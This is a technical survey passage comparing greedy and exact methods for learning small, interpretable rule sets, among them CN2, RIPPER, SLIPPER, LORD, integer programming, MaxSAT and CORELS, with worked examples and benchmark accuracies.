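The learned rule set has three rules and six conditions, and it makes no training errors. But A AND D also covers rows 2 and 3, and B AND D also covers rows 4 and 5, so these two rules would have been enough. C AND D was the best rule when the learner chose it but became redundant later, and plain separate-and-conquer never goes back to delete a redundant rule.

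A learner can keep the model smaller by stopping earlier. If it stops growing the first rule after one condition, the model is the single rule "if D, then positive", which classifies nine of the ten rows correctly. The main greedy learners differ in how they score rules and when they stop.

### How CN2 searches and tests rules

*The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) presents CN2, a rule learner designed for noisy data. AQ considered only rules that make no training errors, and such rules become long when some training examples are mislabeled. CN2 also considers rules that make some training errors. It returns a rule list whose default is the most common class in the training data.

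To find a rule, CN2 uses beam search. It keeps a fixed number of the best partial rules, extends each of them with every possible condition, and keeps the best of the results. A wider beam makes it less likely that one unlucky early condition spoils the rule. CN2 scores a rule by the entropy of the classes among the rows it covers:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of covered rows in class i, and lower entropy is better. Clark and Niblett chose entropy over simple precision because it distinguishes between rules with equal precision. A rule that covers four classes in shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 1.36. A rule that covers two classes in shares of 70% and 30% has an entropy of 0.88, and the learner needs to exclude only one more class.

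CN2 looks for rules for every class, so in the table above it starts with "if not D, then negative". This rule has zero entropy with a single condition. Together with a positive default, it classifies nine of the ten rows correctly.

A rule must also pass a significance test, which compares the classes of the covered rows with what a random choice of the same number of rows would give:

statistic = 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / eᵢ)

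Here fᵢ is the number of covered rows in class i, and eᵢ is the number expected by chance. With two classes, a random rule scores above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 6.63 about 1% of the time, though these cutoffs are only approximate for so few rows. "Not D" scores 5.5, C AND D scores 4.1, and a rule that covers a single positive row scores 1.0. At the 5% level, CN2 can use the first two rules but not the third. At the 1% level, no rule passes and the model is only the default rule. A stricter test therefore reduces the number of rules and limits their length, because each added condition tends to leave fewer covered rows.

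In *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz and Flach found that the test selects rules that differ from random classification, which does not necessarily prevent overfitting. One reason is that the test compares a rule with the whole table rather than with the same rule without its last condition. A rule can therefore pass easily even if its last condition fits noise.

Entropy also ignores how many rows a rule covers. A pure rule for one row scores as well as a pure rule for a hundred. Later versions of CN2 replaced entropy with scores that reward coverage. For a rule that covers p positive and n negative rows, in a table with P positive and N negative rows, two common ones are

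m-estimate = (p + m × P/(P + N)) / (p + n + m)

weighted relative accuracy = (p + n)/(P + N) × [p/(p + n) − P/(P + N)]

The m-estimate adds m imaginary rows with the same class proportions as the whole table, which pulls the scores of rules that cover few rows towards those proportions. On the ten rows above, its score for C AND D is higher than for D alone until m exceeds 20. Weighted relative accuracy is 0.18 for D and 0.16 for C AND D, so a learner that uses it stops at the shorter rule, which covers more rows.

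### How RIPPER prunes and revises

Reduced error pruning, a method older than RIPPER, learned a whole overfitted rule set and then deleted conditions and rules as long as the error on held-out rows fell. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) cites Cohen's 1993 finding that the running time of reduced error pruning can grow with the fourth power of the number of rows. RIPPER instead prunes each rule as soon as it has grown it, using two thirds of the rows for growing and the remaining third for pruning.

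In the growing phase, RIPPER adds the condition with the highest information gain until the rule covers no negative growing rows:

gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁/(p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀ + n₀))]

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the rows covered before and after adding the condition. In the small table, the gain is 3.1 for D, 1.7 for C and 1.0 for A. The factor p₁ gives more weight to conditions that keep many positive rows.

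RIPPER prunes a rule by deleting conditions from its end to maximise (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative pruning rows the rule covers. Suppose D AND C covers 20 positive and 5 negative rows, which gives 0.6, and D alone covers 45 and 5, which gives 0.8. RIPPER then deletes C. The earlier formula depended only on p − n, so it preferred a rule that covered 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative rows to one that covered 1,000 positive rows and 1 negative row.

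RIPPER decides when to stop adding rules by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rules and then identify the rows they misclassify. A rule with k conditions out of c possible ones costs

½ × [‖k‖ + k log₂(c/k) + (c − k) log₂(c/(c − k))] bits,

where ‖k‖ is the cost of writing the number k. Three conditions out of 200 cost about 12 bits. Identifying a single misclassified row among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so such a rule has to correct more than one error to shorten the description. RIPPER keeps adding rules until the total is well above the shortest so far, a margin that Pentaho's *JRip*, the documentation of a common implementation, puts at 64 bits. It then deletes rules whose removal shortens the description. This step can remove a redundant rule such as C AND D, whose deletion causes no new errors.

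In a final revision phase, RIPPER builds two alternatives to each rule, a new rule grown from scratch and the old rule with more conditions added. It prunes both to reduce the error of the whole set and keeps whichever version gives the shortest description. Then it adds rules for any positive rows left uncovered. On 22 of the 37 problems in Cohen's experiments, RIPPER's error was no higher than that of C4.5rules, which converts decision trees into rules. RIPPER's running time grew almost in proportion to the number of rows.

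### Rules with weights

In CN2's and RIPPER's models, each prediction comes from a single rule. SLIPPER, which Cohen and Yoram Singer introduced in 1999, gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights to make a prediction. It learns the rules by boosting, a method that trains repeatedly on the same rows, giving more importance to those the model still gets wrong.

All N training rows start with the weight 1/N. SLIPPER finds a rule and computes p and q, the total weights of the positive and negative rows that it covers. The rule's own weight is

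α = ½ ln[(p + ε)/(q + ε)], with ε = 1/(2N)

SLIPPER then multiplies the weight of each covered positive row by e^(−α) and that of each covered negative row by e^α, and rescales all row weights to add up to 1. The model predicts that a row is positive if the sum of the weights of the rules that cover it, plus a constant b, exceeds zero.

For C AND D in the small table, p is 0.4 and q is 0, so α is ½ ln 9, or 1.1. Rows 2 to 5 then have a third of their old weight relative to the other rows. SLIPPER keeps these rows, which separate-and-conquer would have removed, so its later rules are learned from more data but may also overlap more. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, sets the number of rounds and so limits the rule count.

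Weights can greatly reduce the number of rules needed. For example, the points score "at least 5 of 10" needs only ten one-condition rules of equal weight instead of 252 unweighted rules, but the reader has to add up the weights. Suppose b is −1 and three rules have weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The rule with weight 1.1 is enough for a positive prediction, but the other two are enough only together. No rule by itself can be read as a statement about the class.

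Readers can work out a prediction more easily with SLIPPER than with ordinary boosting. A rule that doesn't cover a row adds nothing, and all weights apart from b are positive, so a reader can stop as soon as the sum is above zero. For a negative prediction, the reader may have to check every rule. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) found SLIPPER the strongest of 12 interpretable learners on eight tables. It used about nine rules on average when trained on 2,000 rows. They also let a language model write rules inside SLIPPER's loop.

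RuleFit, published by Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu in 2008, separates finding rules from choosing them. It first grows many decision trees and turns every node below the root into a rule, made of the conditions on the path to that node. A tree with eight leaves and two branches at each split gives 14 rules. RuleFit then fits a weighted sum of all the rules, usually together with the original numeric features, by minimising

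Σ loss(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σ |aₖ|

F is the weighted sum, aₖ is the weight of its k-th term, and the second part is the lasso penalty, which shrinks every weight and sets many to exactly zero. For example, if the terms are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, a penalty of 0.2 changes weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.

The lasso penalizes the size of the weights, so a rule with five conditions is penalized no more than a rule with one condition and the same weight. It limits the number of rules only indirectly, and only the depth of the trees limits rule length. RuleFit's weights can also be negative, so a later rule may cancel an earlier one and the reader can't stop early. The reader also has to add the contributions of any numeric features.

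### Early evidence for very small models

Holte (1993) tested how accurate rules based on a single feature could be. The 1R program picks one feature and predicts a class for each of its values or intervals, so its model is a few one-condition rules. On most of 16 commonly used datasets, these models were only a few percentage points less accurate than the decision trees of C4, a leading learner of the time. Holte also cited a 1990 study in which rules with at most two features outperformed more complex ones on four of five datasets.

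Complex models may have done well on these datasets despite being larger than necessary. In *An experimental evaluation of simplicity in rule learning*, Rückert and De Raedt (2008) examined this by comparing established rule learners with SL2, a program built to find small rule sets. They concluded that much smaller sets could reach similar accuracy.

SL2 searches over whole rule sets. It starts with k random rules and picks a misclassified row at each step. If the row is positive, SL2 deletes a condition from the rule closest to covering it. If the row is negative, SL2 adds a condition to a rule that covers it. The search runs for up to 100,000 steps, and some of the choices are random so that it can escape from dead ends. SL2 repeats the search with one rule, then two, then three, and stops when the accuracy estimated by cross-validation falls. Finally, it looks for a set with the same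 number of rules and fewer conditions that is at least as accurate on the training data.

*A Statistical Approach to Rule Learning* (Rückert, 2008) gives results for 18 two-class datasets, averaged over ten runs of tenfold cross-validation. The comparison includes three learners not described above: FOIL, a covering algorithm; PART, which takes rules from partly grown decision trees; and C5.0, which converts full trees into rules.

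| Learner | Accuracy | Rules | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 82.6% | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| CN2 with weighted relative accuracy | 82.4% | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| RIPPER | 83.2% | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| RIPPER without revision | 82.4% | 5.3 | 19.3 |
| C5.0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 30.9 |
| FOIL | 77.5% | 13.5 | 158.8 |
| PART | 82.0% | 18.8 | 122.0 |
| CN2 with entropy | 83.3% | 40.3 | 134.2 |
| One-level tree | 77.2% | – | – |

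Across the datasets, FOIL was the only learner whose accuracy differed from SL2's by a clearly significant amount, and it was less accurate. On the Pima diabetes data, CN2 learned 114 rules with 395 conditions and classified 69.7% of rows correctly, while SL2 used 1.1 rules with six conditions and reached 72.1%. SL2's models were not always this small. On a set of chess endgames, it used nine rules and reached 98.1%.

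SL2 was much less accurate than RIPPER on some datasets, which the averages do not show. On the Cleveland and Statlog heart disease datasets, SL2 used 1.3 and 1.2 rules and classified 72.9% and 72.1% of rows correctly. RIPPER used about 3.5 rules on each and reached 79.5% and 80.6%. The two extra rules were associated with seven or eight more points of accuracy, so SL2 had probably stopped too early. On the small labor-negotiations dataset, SL2 was more accurate, reaching 94.2% with 1.1 rules, while RIPPER reached 83.7% with 2.7.

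Some of the ties are also weak evidence about rules, because SL2 did no better than a constant prediction. This happened on the German credit data, where 70% of applicants belong to the larger class and SL2's accuracy was exactly 70.0%, and also on the breast cancer recurrence data and a thyroid dataset called *sick*. The one-level trees were at most 0.2 points less accurate than SL2 on 11 of the 18 datasets, and 6 to 32 points less accurate on the other seven. Holte's result thus holds for many public datasets, but one feature is far from enough for some of them.

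SL2's size advantage is smaller when measured in conditions instead of rules. Its average rule has more than five conditions, while RIPPER's has about three. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, SL2's 1.3 rules contained 18 conditions, more than the 14 in C5.0's seven rules. Rückert chose rule count as the main measure partly because cross-validation is too noisy to detect the effect of a single condition. The other learners mostly ran with default settings, and stricter settings might have made their models smaller.

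### LORD and the case for many rules

Small rule sets matched larger ones in that comparison, but Rückert also found that bagging could improve RIPPER's accuracy. He trained RIPPER on resampled copies of the data and had the resulting twenty rule sets vote. Accuracy rose on 34 of 35 datasets, by as much as 11.2 points. Part of the gain may come from the voting itself because, as Rückert notes, a vote can express point-based scores that would take many rules to write as a DNF.

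LORD, the learner of Huynh and colleagues, keeps many rules but classifies each new row with only the highest-scoring rule that covers it. Huynh and colleagues object to separate-and-conquer because a rule chosen to cover many rows may not be the best rule for any one of them, and because later rules depend on the data that earlier ones have left. LORD therefore looks for the best rule for every training row, using only conditions that hold for that row, and never removes rows. It scores rules by the m-estimate with m = 0.1, which favours specific rules. A filter then keeps only rules that are the best available for at least one training row.

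On the ten-row table, LORD keeps five rules and a default. The rules "A and D", "B and D", and "C and D" predict positive, while "not D" and "not A and not B" predict negative. For row 10, LORD first builds "not C and not A and not B", then drops "not C" because the shorter rule covers two negative rows instead of one.

LORD and the smallest perfect set, (A AND D) OR (B AND D), make the same predictions on all ten training rows but differ on a new row where C and D hold and A and B don't. LORD predicts positive because C AND D has the higher score, while the two-rule set predicts negative. We can't tell from the table which prediction is right.

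Huynh and colleagues compared LORD with other rule learners on 24 public datasets. On the 22 that RIPPER could process, LORD's average accuracy was 92.7% and RIPPER's was 91.5%, but LORD used an average of 9,391 rules, about 84 times RIPPER's 112. Choosing m separately for each dataset raised LORD's average accuracy to 93.1%, but this figure is biased upward because the researchers chose m using the same accuracy they report. Even then, the difference from RIPPER was not statistically significant.

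The accuracy gained from the extra rules varied widely. On the board game Connect-4, LORD reached 81.9% accuracy with 14,341 rules, while RIPPER reached 75.4% with 129. On census data both reached 95.1%, LORD with 19,230 rules and RIPPER with 48. On a dataset of body postures RIPPER was more accurate, with 98.7% against LORD's 95.3%, but only when it chose its own cut-offs for splitting numeric features into intervals. With the same intervals as LORD, its accuracy fell to 94.3%.

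A faster version of LORD learns a new rule only when the existing rules misclassify or fail to cover a training row. It produced a third fewer rules than the original, with almost the same accuracy, so many of the original rules contributed little to accuracy. Each prediction still depends on one rule with three or four conditions. Huynh and colleagues argue that this rule can explain a single case, but acknowledge that the whole set is hard to understand.

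### Size or search

A greedy learner returns one model, which depends on its scoring and stopping rules. If a small model predicts poorly, a better search might have found a more accurate one of the same size.

Changing only the search can alter both the size and the accuracy of a rule set. In Rückert's experiments, RIPPER's revision phase reduced the average from 5.3 to 4.4 rules and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.2%. The extra rules came from the search and were not needed to model the data. Replacing entropy with weighted relative accuracy in CN2 cut its rule sets from 40 rules to three and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

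The German credit data appear in both large comparisons, and RIPPER's accuracy was similar in the two, at 70.6% and 71.1%. SL2 reached 70.0% with 1.5 rules, and LORD reached 75.0% with 296. More rules did not always bring higher accuracy, as CN2 reached only 72.0% with 124 rules, PART 68.8% with 61, and FOIL 60.9% with 36, well below the accuracy of a constant prediction. The problem may not need hundreds of rules. A set of ten might also reach 75%, since none of these learners establishes the best accuracy possible with ten rules.

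## Exact optimisation of accuracy and size on training data

A greedy learner returns a rule set without any evidence that it is the best of its size. An exact learner minimises an objective, usually the number of training errors plus a size penalty, and searches until it can prove that no model of the permitted kind has a lower total. Checking every model individually works only for tiny tables. Eight yes-or-no features and their negations give 128 possible rules of one or two conditions and 275,584,033 sets of up to five such rules. Exact learners therefore rely on solvers that can exclude large groups of models at once.

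### Rule learning as an integer programme

Pammer and colleagues express the task as a mixed integer linear programme. In such a problem, a solver minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. The user fixes the number of rules, ℓ, in advance. The table has n rows and m yes-or-no columns, xₖᵢ is the value of column i in row k, and yₖ is 1 if the row is positive. The basic version has four kinds of variable, all either 0 or 1:

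- wᵢⱼ is 1 if rule j contains condition i
- hₖⱼ is 1 if rule j holds on row k
- ŷₖ is 1 if the model predicts that row k is positive
- eₖ is 1 if the model misclassifies row k

The solver minimises

Σ eₖ + α√(n/m) × Σ wᵢⱼ

The first sum is the number of training errors and the second is the number of conditions, so each condition adds as much to the objective as α√(n/m) training errors.

Inequalities tie the variables together. Let fₖⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − xₖᵢ)wᵢⱼ, the number of conditions in rule j that fail on row k. Then

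1 − hₖⱼ ≤ fₖⱼ ≤ m(1 − hₖⱼ)

The left side forces hₖⱼ to be 1 if no condition fails, and the right side forces it to be 0 if at least one does. The inequalities ŷₖ ≥ hₖⱼ for every rule and ŷₖ ≤ Σⱼ hₖⱼ make the prediction an OR of the rules. The inequalities eₖ ≥ ŷₖ − yₖ and eₖ ≥ yₖ − ŷₖ set eₖ to 1 for a wrong prediction, and the minimisation keeps it at 0 otherwise.

### A proof for ten rows

The ten-row table from the discussion of greedy learners is small enough to solve by hand. Its positive rows, 1 to 6, all have feature D and either A or B. Each negative row, 7 to 10, has exactly one of A, B, C and D. In this example, the model may have two rules and no negated conditions. With α = 0.06, the value Pammer and colleagues use, the penalty for each condition is 0.06 × √(10/4), or 0.095 errors.

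The model (A AND D) OR (B AND D) has four conditions and makes no errors, so its objective value is 0.38. Row 1 has only A and D. It meets both conditions of the first rule, so h is 1 for that rule, but it lacks B, so h is 0 for the second. The model needs only one rule to hold to predict positive, so it correctly predicts positive for row 1.

No model has an objective value below 0.38. A model with even one error has a value of at least 1, so any model below 0.38 must be error-free. An error-free model can't contain an empty rule, which would hold on every row, or a rule with one condition, because each feature alone covers a negative row. Two rules therefore need at least four conditions, which gives a value of 0.38.

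A solver proves optimality more mechanically, by branch and bound. It first lets the variables take fractional values. The best solution then sets every w to 1/3, makes no errors and has an objective value of 0.25. Fractional conditions don't form a real rule set, but allowing them cannot raise the minimum, so no real rule set has an objective value below 0.25. The solver then splits the problem in two, for example by requiring D in the first rule in one part and forbidding it in the other, and computes a new bound for each part. It drops a part when the bound is no lower than the objective value of the best model found so far. Once no parts remain, that model is optimal. If time runs out earlier, the solver can still report the gap between its best model's objective value and the lowest remaining bound, but it has not proved optimality.

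The proof of optimality holds only for one training table, one binarisation and one penalty per condition. If the penalty is 0.6 errors per condition, the single rule "if D, then positive" is better than the error-free pair because its total is lower (2.2 against 2.4).

An empty rule would make every prediction positive, so a rule that the model doesn't need becomes a copy of the shortest one. That is why the total includes D twice. Users can delete the copies afterwards, but the objective counts them during optimisation. With 20 rules, the number Pammer and colleagues use for their artificial data, and the original α of 0.095, the objective is 2.9 for "if D" and 3.8 for the error-free pair. The optimum is now "if D", which makes an error that the optimum with two rules avoided, although the data and α are the same.

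### Speed and held-out accuracy

Because the solver minimises errors, many of the inequalities are unnecessary. Pammer and colleagues' advanced version drops the ŷ variables and the h variables of negative rows, and lets the remaining h and e variables be continuous. This leaves mℓ binary variables instead of mℓ + n(ℓ + 2), or 8 instead of 48 in the ten-row example. Their fastest variant also merges groups of constraints, which requires the remaining h variables to be binary again.

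The comparison of the versions used 20 artificial tables, each with 1,024 rows and ten features. After two minutes, the basic version averaged 90.6% accuracy on held-out rows and the fastest variant 97.7%. After six minutes, the averages were 98.3% and 99.6%. Both versions describe the same models and the same objective, so many of the two-minute models can't have been optimal.

The main comparison used nine datasets from the public UCI repository, with 435 to 8,124 rows and 17 to 116 binary features. The competing methods were a DNF learner based on a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true; LORD, the many-rule learner of Huynh and colleagues; RIPPER; and the decision-tree learner CART. All accuracies come from tenfold cross-validation, which tests each model on held-out rows.

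| Dataset | Time limit (s) | Integer programme | SAT | LORD | RIPPER | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast | 300 | 96.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| car-evaluation | 1,200 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 7,200 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| monk-1 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
| monk-2 | 180 | 100% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 73.5% | 97.8% |
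| monk-3 | 1,800 | 98.9% | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| mushroom | 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| tic-tac-toe | 600 | 100% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 93.2% |
| vote | 200 | 96.6% | 91.0% | 95.4% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| Mean | | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 97.3% |

The integer programme was best or tied for best on every table. Much of its average lead comes from monk-2, an artificial problem in which a row is positive when exactly two of six conditions hold. Without that table, the lead over RIPPER falls from 4.6 points to 1.9, and the lead over LORD from 2.2 points to less than one. The result on monk-2 shows that a global search can find a pattern that greedy search misses, but the pattern isn't compact, because writing it as a DNF takes 15 rules of six conditions each.

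Pammer and colleagues' comparison supports exact optimisation as a way to learn accurate rule sets, but they report neither the sizes of the learned models nor the optimality gaps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurate a set of five rules can be, or which models the solver proved optimal.

On larger tables, the solver needs a good starting rule set or a restricted search. The Adult census table has more than 48,000 rows and 130 binary features. Held-out accuracy was 76.1% after 15 minutes, the same as a constant prediction, and 80.3% after two hours. When the solver started from RIPPER's rule set, it reached 84.8% in five minutes and 85.2% in two hours. Accuracy rose to 85.5%, the best result, when the search also excluded 70% of the conditions that RIPPER had left unused in each rule. However, a completed proof of optimality would then cover only the remaining conditions.

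### How many rows a rule must cover

Solvers can also save time by discarding rules that can't belong to any optimal model. Suppose that the objective charges c errors per condition and b errors per rule, and that unused rules are free. Take an optimal rule set and delete one rule, r. The penalty falls by c × len(r) + b. Predictions change only on the rows that r covers and no other rule does, and only the positive ones among them become errors. Let u(r) be the number of these positive rows. The deletion adds at most u(r) errors, and it can't lower the total because the set was optimal. Therefore

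u(r) ≥ c × len(r) + b

If the penalty is one error per condition and two per rule, a rule with three conditions must add at least five positive rows to offset its penalty. The solver can therefore delete every three-condition rule that covers fewer than five positive rows before the search begins. The greedy learner's solution to the ten-row table includes a redundant rule, C AND D, that adds no positive rows, so it cannot offset any positive penalty.

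A similar argument limits the rule count. Every rule adds at least c + b = 3 to the total, so if the best model found so far has a total of 40, an optimal model has at most 13 rules. The limit tightens whenever the solver finds a better model.

The bound means that a size penalty sets a minimum number of cases that a rule must account for. If only four patients in the table have a rare form of a disease, an optimal model with these penalties won't contain a three-condition rule just for them, even if that rule would always be right.

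### SAT and MaxSAT

A SAT solver determines whether a set of constraints can be satisfied, so a learner must run it several times to find a minimum. In their 2020 paper, Yu and colleagues use one to test whether some rule set with N entries classifies every training row correctly, counting one entry for each condition and one for each rule's predicted class. They start with N = 1 and increase it until such a rule set exists. The failure at the previous N proves that no smaller error-free set exists. The formula places the rules end to end in the N entries and records, for each entry, which rows satisfy the current rule so far. Its size is proportional to N × rows × features, so the method soon becomes impractical for large models on large tables.

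MaxSAT solvers can handle a trade-off directly. They take hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, each with a weight, and minimise the total weight of the soft clauses that fail. MLIC, which Dmitry Malioutov and Kuldeep Meel published in 2018, uses such a solver to learn a CNF with a fixed number of clauses. It minimises

total conditions + λ × training errors

Each possible condition has a soft clause of weight 1, which is violated if the model includes the condition. Each row has a soft clause of weight λ, which is violated if the model misclassifies the row. The hard clauses ensure that the model classifies a row correctly unless the solver has counted an error for it.

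Ghosh and Meel (2020) tested MLIC on nine tables with a limit of 1,000 seconds. MLIC ran out of time on six, including one with only 569 rows. Their learner, IMLI, splits the training rows into small parts and solves them in turn. For each part, it minimises λ times the number of errors plus the number of changes to the model from the previous part. Its average time never exceeded about a minute, even with 50,000 rows. But each solution is optimal only for its own step, so the final model isn't guaranteed to be optimal for the whole table.

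IMLI's average test accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower than MLIC's and 0.1 lower than RIPPER's. The accuracies of all three are somewhat optimistic, because Ghosh and Meel chose each learner's settings by test accuracy. On separate validation rows, IMLI was 3.1 points below MLIC and 2.3 below RIPPER. The relation between size and accuracy varied by dataset. On breast cancer data, IMLI averaged 89.7% with two conditions, RIPPER 92.2% with about eight and MLIC 94.0% with about 15. On Parkinson's disease data, MLIC was the most accurate at 97.5% and had the smallest models, with two conditions.

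For the Adult data, IMLI learned a single rule with 28 conditions, 11 of which exclude people from particular countries, such as Hungary and Laos. Few people would call this compact, even though the rule count is as low as possible. The rule could grow this long because λ was 5 or 10, so adding a condition increases the objective by at most a fifth as much as misclassifying a row, and a condition is worth adding if it corrects a single row.

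Other exact learners penalise conditions very differently. For a table with 40,000 rows and 130 features, the penalty for each condition equals 0.1 or 0.2 errors at IMLI's settings and about one error at Pammer and colleagues' setting. Yu and colleagues also have a MaxSAT version that allows training errors and sets the penalty as a share of all rows, which gives 200, 2,000 or 20,000 errors in their three main settings. They also tried dividing these penalties by the number of features, which reduces the lowest to about two errors. A model that is provably optimal under one of these penalties can be far from optimal under another.

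The highest size penalty made the problem much easier to solve. With half an hour for each of 1,065 training sets, made from 71 datasets, the search finished on 1,024 at this penalty, while the single-formula version of the error-free search finished on 196. But at this penalty a condition has to correct errors on half of all rows to be worth adding, and more than 400 of the resulting models had no conditions and always predicted the same class. The models averaged 4.2 entries and 60.9% test accuracy, compared with 35.1 entries and 68.1% for RIPPER, with unsolved cases counted as 0% accuracy.

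On the training sets that every learner could solve, the error-free models had the highest test accuracy, at 85.9%, compared with 80.5% for RIPPER and 67.4% for the setting with a high penalty on size. This comparison probably favours exact rules, because it includes only datasets for which a solver could find a small, perfect rule set in half an hour. Yu and colleagues also say that no machine-learning model could exceed 85.9% on these datasets. The solver's proof doesn't support this, because it covers only size and errors on the training rows. Many different models may fit those rows perfectly and still give different predictions for new ones.

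### Selecting from a pool of candidate rules

Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, avoid encoding a whole rule set in one formula. In the first stage, a MaxSAT solver lists the error-free rules from which no condition can be dropped without covering a row of the wrong class. For the positive class in the ten-row table there are five: A AND C, B AND C, A AND D, B AND D, and C AND D. In the second stage, an integer programme chooses among them. With bⱼ = 1 if rule j is chosen, it minimises

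Σ sⱼbⱼ, subject to at least one chosen rule covering each positive row

Setting every sⱼ to 1 minimises the rule count, and setting sⱼ to the length of rule j minimises the total number of conditions. In the example, only A AND D covers row 1 and only B AND D covers row 6, so the rule set must include both. Together they cover all six positive rows. No smaller error-free set exists, even with negated conditions.

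The first stage can produce a very long list, up to 326,399 rules for one training set. Ignatiev and colleagues shorten it by skipping any rule that covers only rows already covered by a single earlier rule. The skipped rules are never needed because the solver finds shorter rules first. This reduced the longest list to 8,865 rules and the average list from 19,604 rules to 564. When minimising the total number of conditions, the method solved 800 of the same 1,065 training sets, while Yu and colleagues' method solved 351.

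The experiments also showed that minimising the number of rules can almost double the total number of conditions and class labels in a rule set. On training sets that both programs solved, this total averaged 116 for the sets with the fewest rules and 62 for the sets that minimised the total itself. Ignatiev and colleagues did not compare test accuracy, assuming that it would be nearly identical for all methods that fit the training data perfectly.

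For wide tables, even the list of candidate rules can be too long. With 130 columns, there are 357,760 rules of exactly three conditions. Column generation starts with a small pool of rules and adds another only if it would improve the solution. Dash, Günlük and Wei applied it to rule sets in 2018. Their integer programme, as Yu and colleagues describe it, has one variable for every possible rule and caps complexity. It minimises the number of uncovered positive rows plus, for each negative row, the number of rules that cover it.

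The solver first solves a relaxed version of the problem using only the rules in the pool. The solution gives each positive row a value equal to how much the objective would fall if that row no longer needed covering. A search called pricing then looks for a rule whose positive rows have a total value greater than the number of negative rows it covers plus its share of the complexity cap. If the pool for the ten-row table contains only C AND D, rows 1 and 6 are uncovered and have a value of 1, and the other positive rows have a value of 0. A AND D covers row 1 and no negative rows, so the solver adds it if the cap leaves room.

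When pricing proves that no useful rule remains, the relaxed solution gives a lower bound for all possible rule sets, including those with rules that the solver never listed. For large tables, Dash and colleagues use heuristic pricing, which may miss useful rules, so the bound no longer holds. Their objective also counts a negative row once for each rule that covers it, so even a proven optimum may make more errors than another rule set of the same size.

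### Rule lists: CORELS and SamRuLe

CORELS, which Angelino and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses branch and bound to find the rule list that minimises the share of misclassified rows plus α times the number of rules. The search builds lists from the top. Each row gets its prediction from the first rule it satisfies, and later rules cannot change it. The errors made by the first few rules are therefore a lower bound on the errors of every list that begins with them.

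In the ten-row table, suppose that a list's penalty is its number of errors plus 0.6 for each rule (α = 0.06). The list "if not D, then negative; else positive" misclassifies only row 10, so its penalty is 1.6. A list that begins "if A, then positive" misclassifies row 7 whatever comes next. If it stops there, its default makes three more errors. If it continues, it has at least two rules and a penalty of at least 2.2. CORELS can therefore discard all lists that begin this way without building them.

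The deletion argument also sets a minimum coverage for rules in CORELS. Removing a rule from a list passes the rows it decided to later rules, which at worst misclassify all of them. Each rule in an optimal list must therefore correctly classify at least αn of the rows it decides, which is 400 rows when α = 0.01 and n = 40,000.

Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, note that exact methods such as CORELS don't scale to large tables. Their learner, SamRuLe, runs an exact method on a random sample instead. Let L(R) be the objective for list R on the full table, R* the best list for that table, and R′ the best list for the sample. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

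L(R′) ≤ L(R*) + ε × max(L(R*), θ)

The user chooses ε, θ and δ. The required sample size grows roughly as (ω + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²θ), where ω = kz ln(2ed/z) + 2 for up to k rules of up to z conditions over d features. The formula doesn't include the number of rows in the full table. For five one-condition rules over 179 features, with ε = 0.5 and θ = δ = 0.05, about 19,000 rows are enough, even for a table of five million rows, the size of one of Pellegrina and Vandin's.

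The guarantee is loose at these settings, because SamRuLe may return a list with an objective of 30% when the best list has one of 20%. In the experiments, the actual differences were orders of magnitude smaller than the optimal objective, and SamRuLe was up to about 100 times faster than CORELS. However, Pellegrina and Vandin had copied the rows of six of their eight tables 100 or 200 times to make them larger. Their Adult table originally had 32,561 rows, and the formula requires a sample of about half of them (16,000) for their limit of four rules and the settings above. Sampling saves much less time on a table of that size than on one with millions of distinct rows. The guarantee applies to the full training table, so test accuracy still needs a separate check.

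### An early set of measured fronts

Each exact solution gives one point on the Pareto front of size and training error, so researchers find more points by repeating the optimisation with different penalties on size. In *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2015) used 18 penalties, from 0.0001 to 50, and one to five rules. They ran tenfold cross-validation on four small medical and sonar datasets.

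Their most successful methods replace the error count with a finer measure. An uncovered positive row adds to the total the smallest number of conditions that must be removed for some rule to cover it. A negative row adds one for each rule that covers it. One method, alternating minimisation, assigns each positive row to the rule closest to covering it, relearns all the rules for their assigned rows, and repeats. Each relearning step solves a relaxed problem and rounds the result to whole conditions. The models are therefore not proven optimal, and better ones of the same size may exist.

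The table gives the lowest test error of alternating minimisation over the 18 penalties.

| Number of rules | Liver disorders | Pima diabetes | Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 26.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 24.9% | 15.4% |

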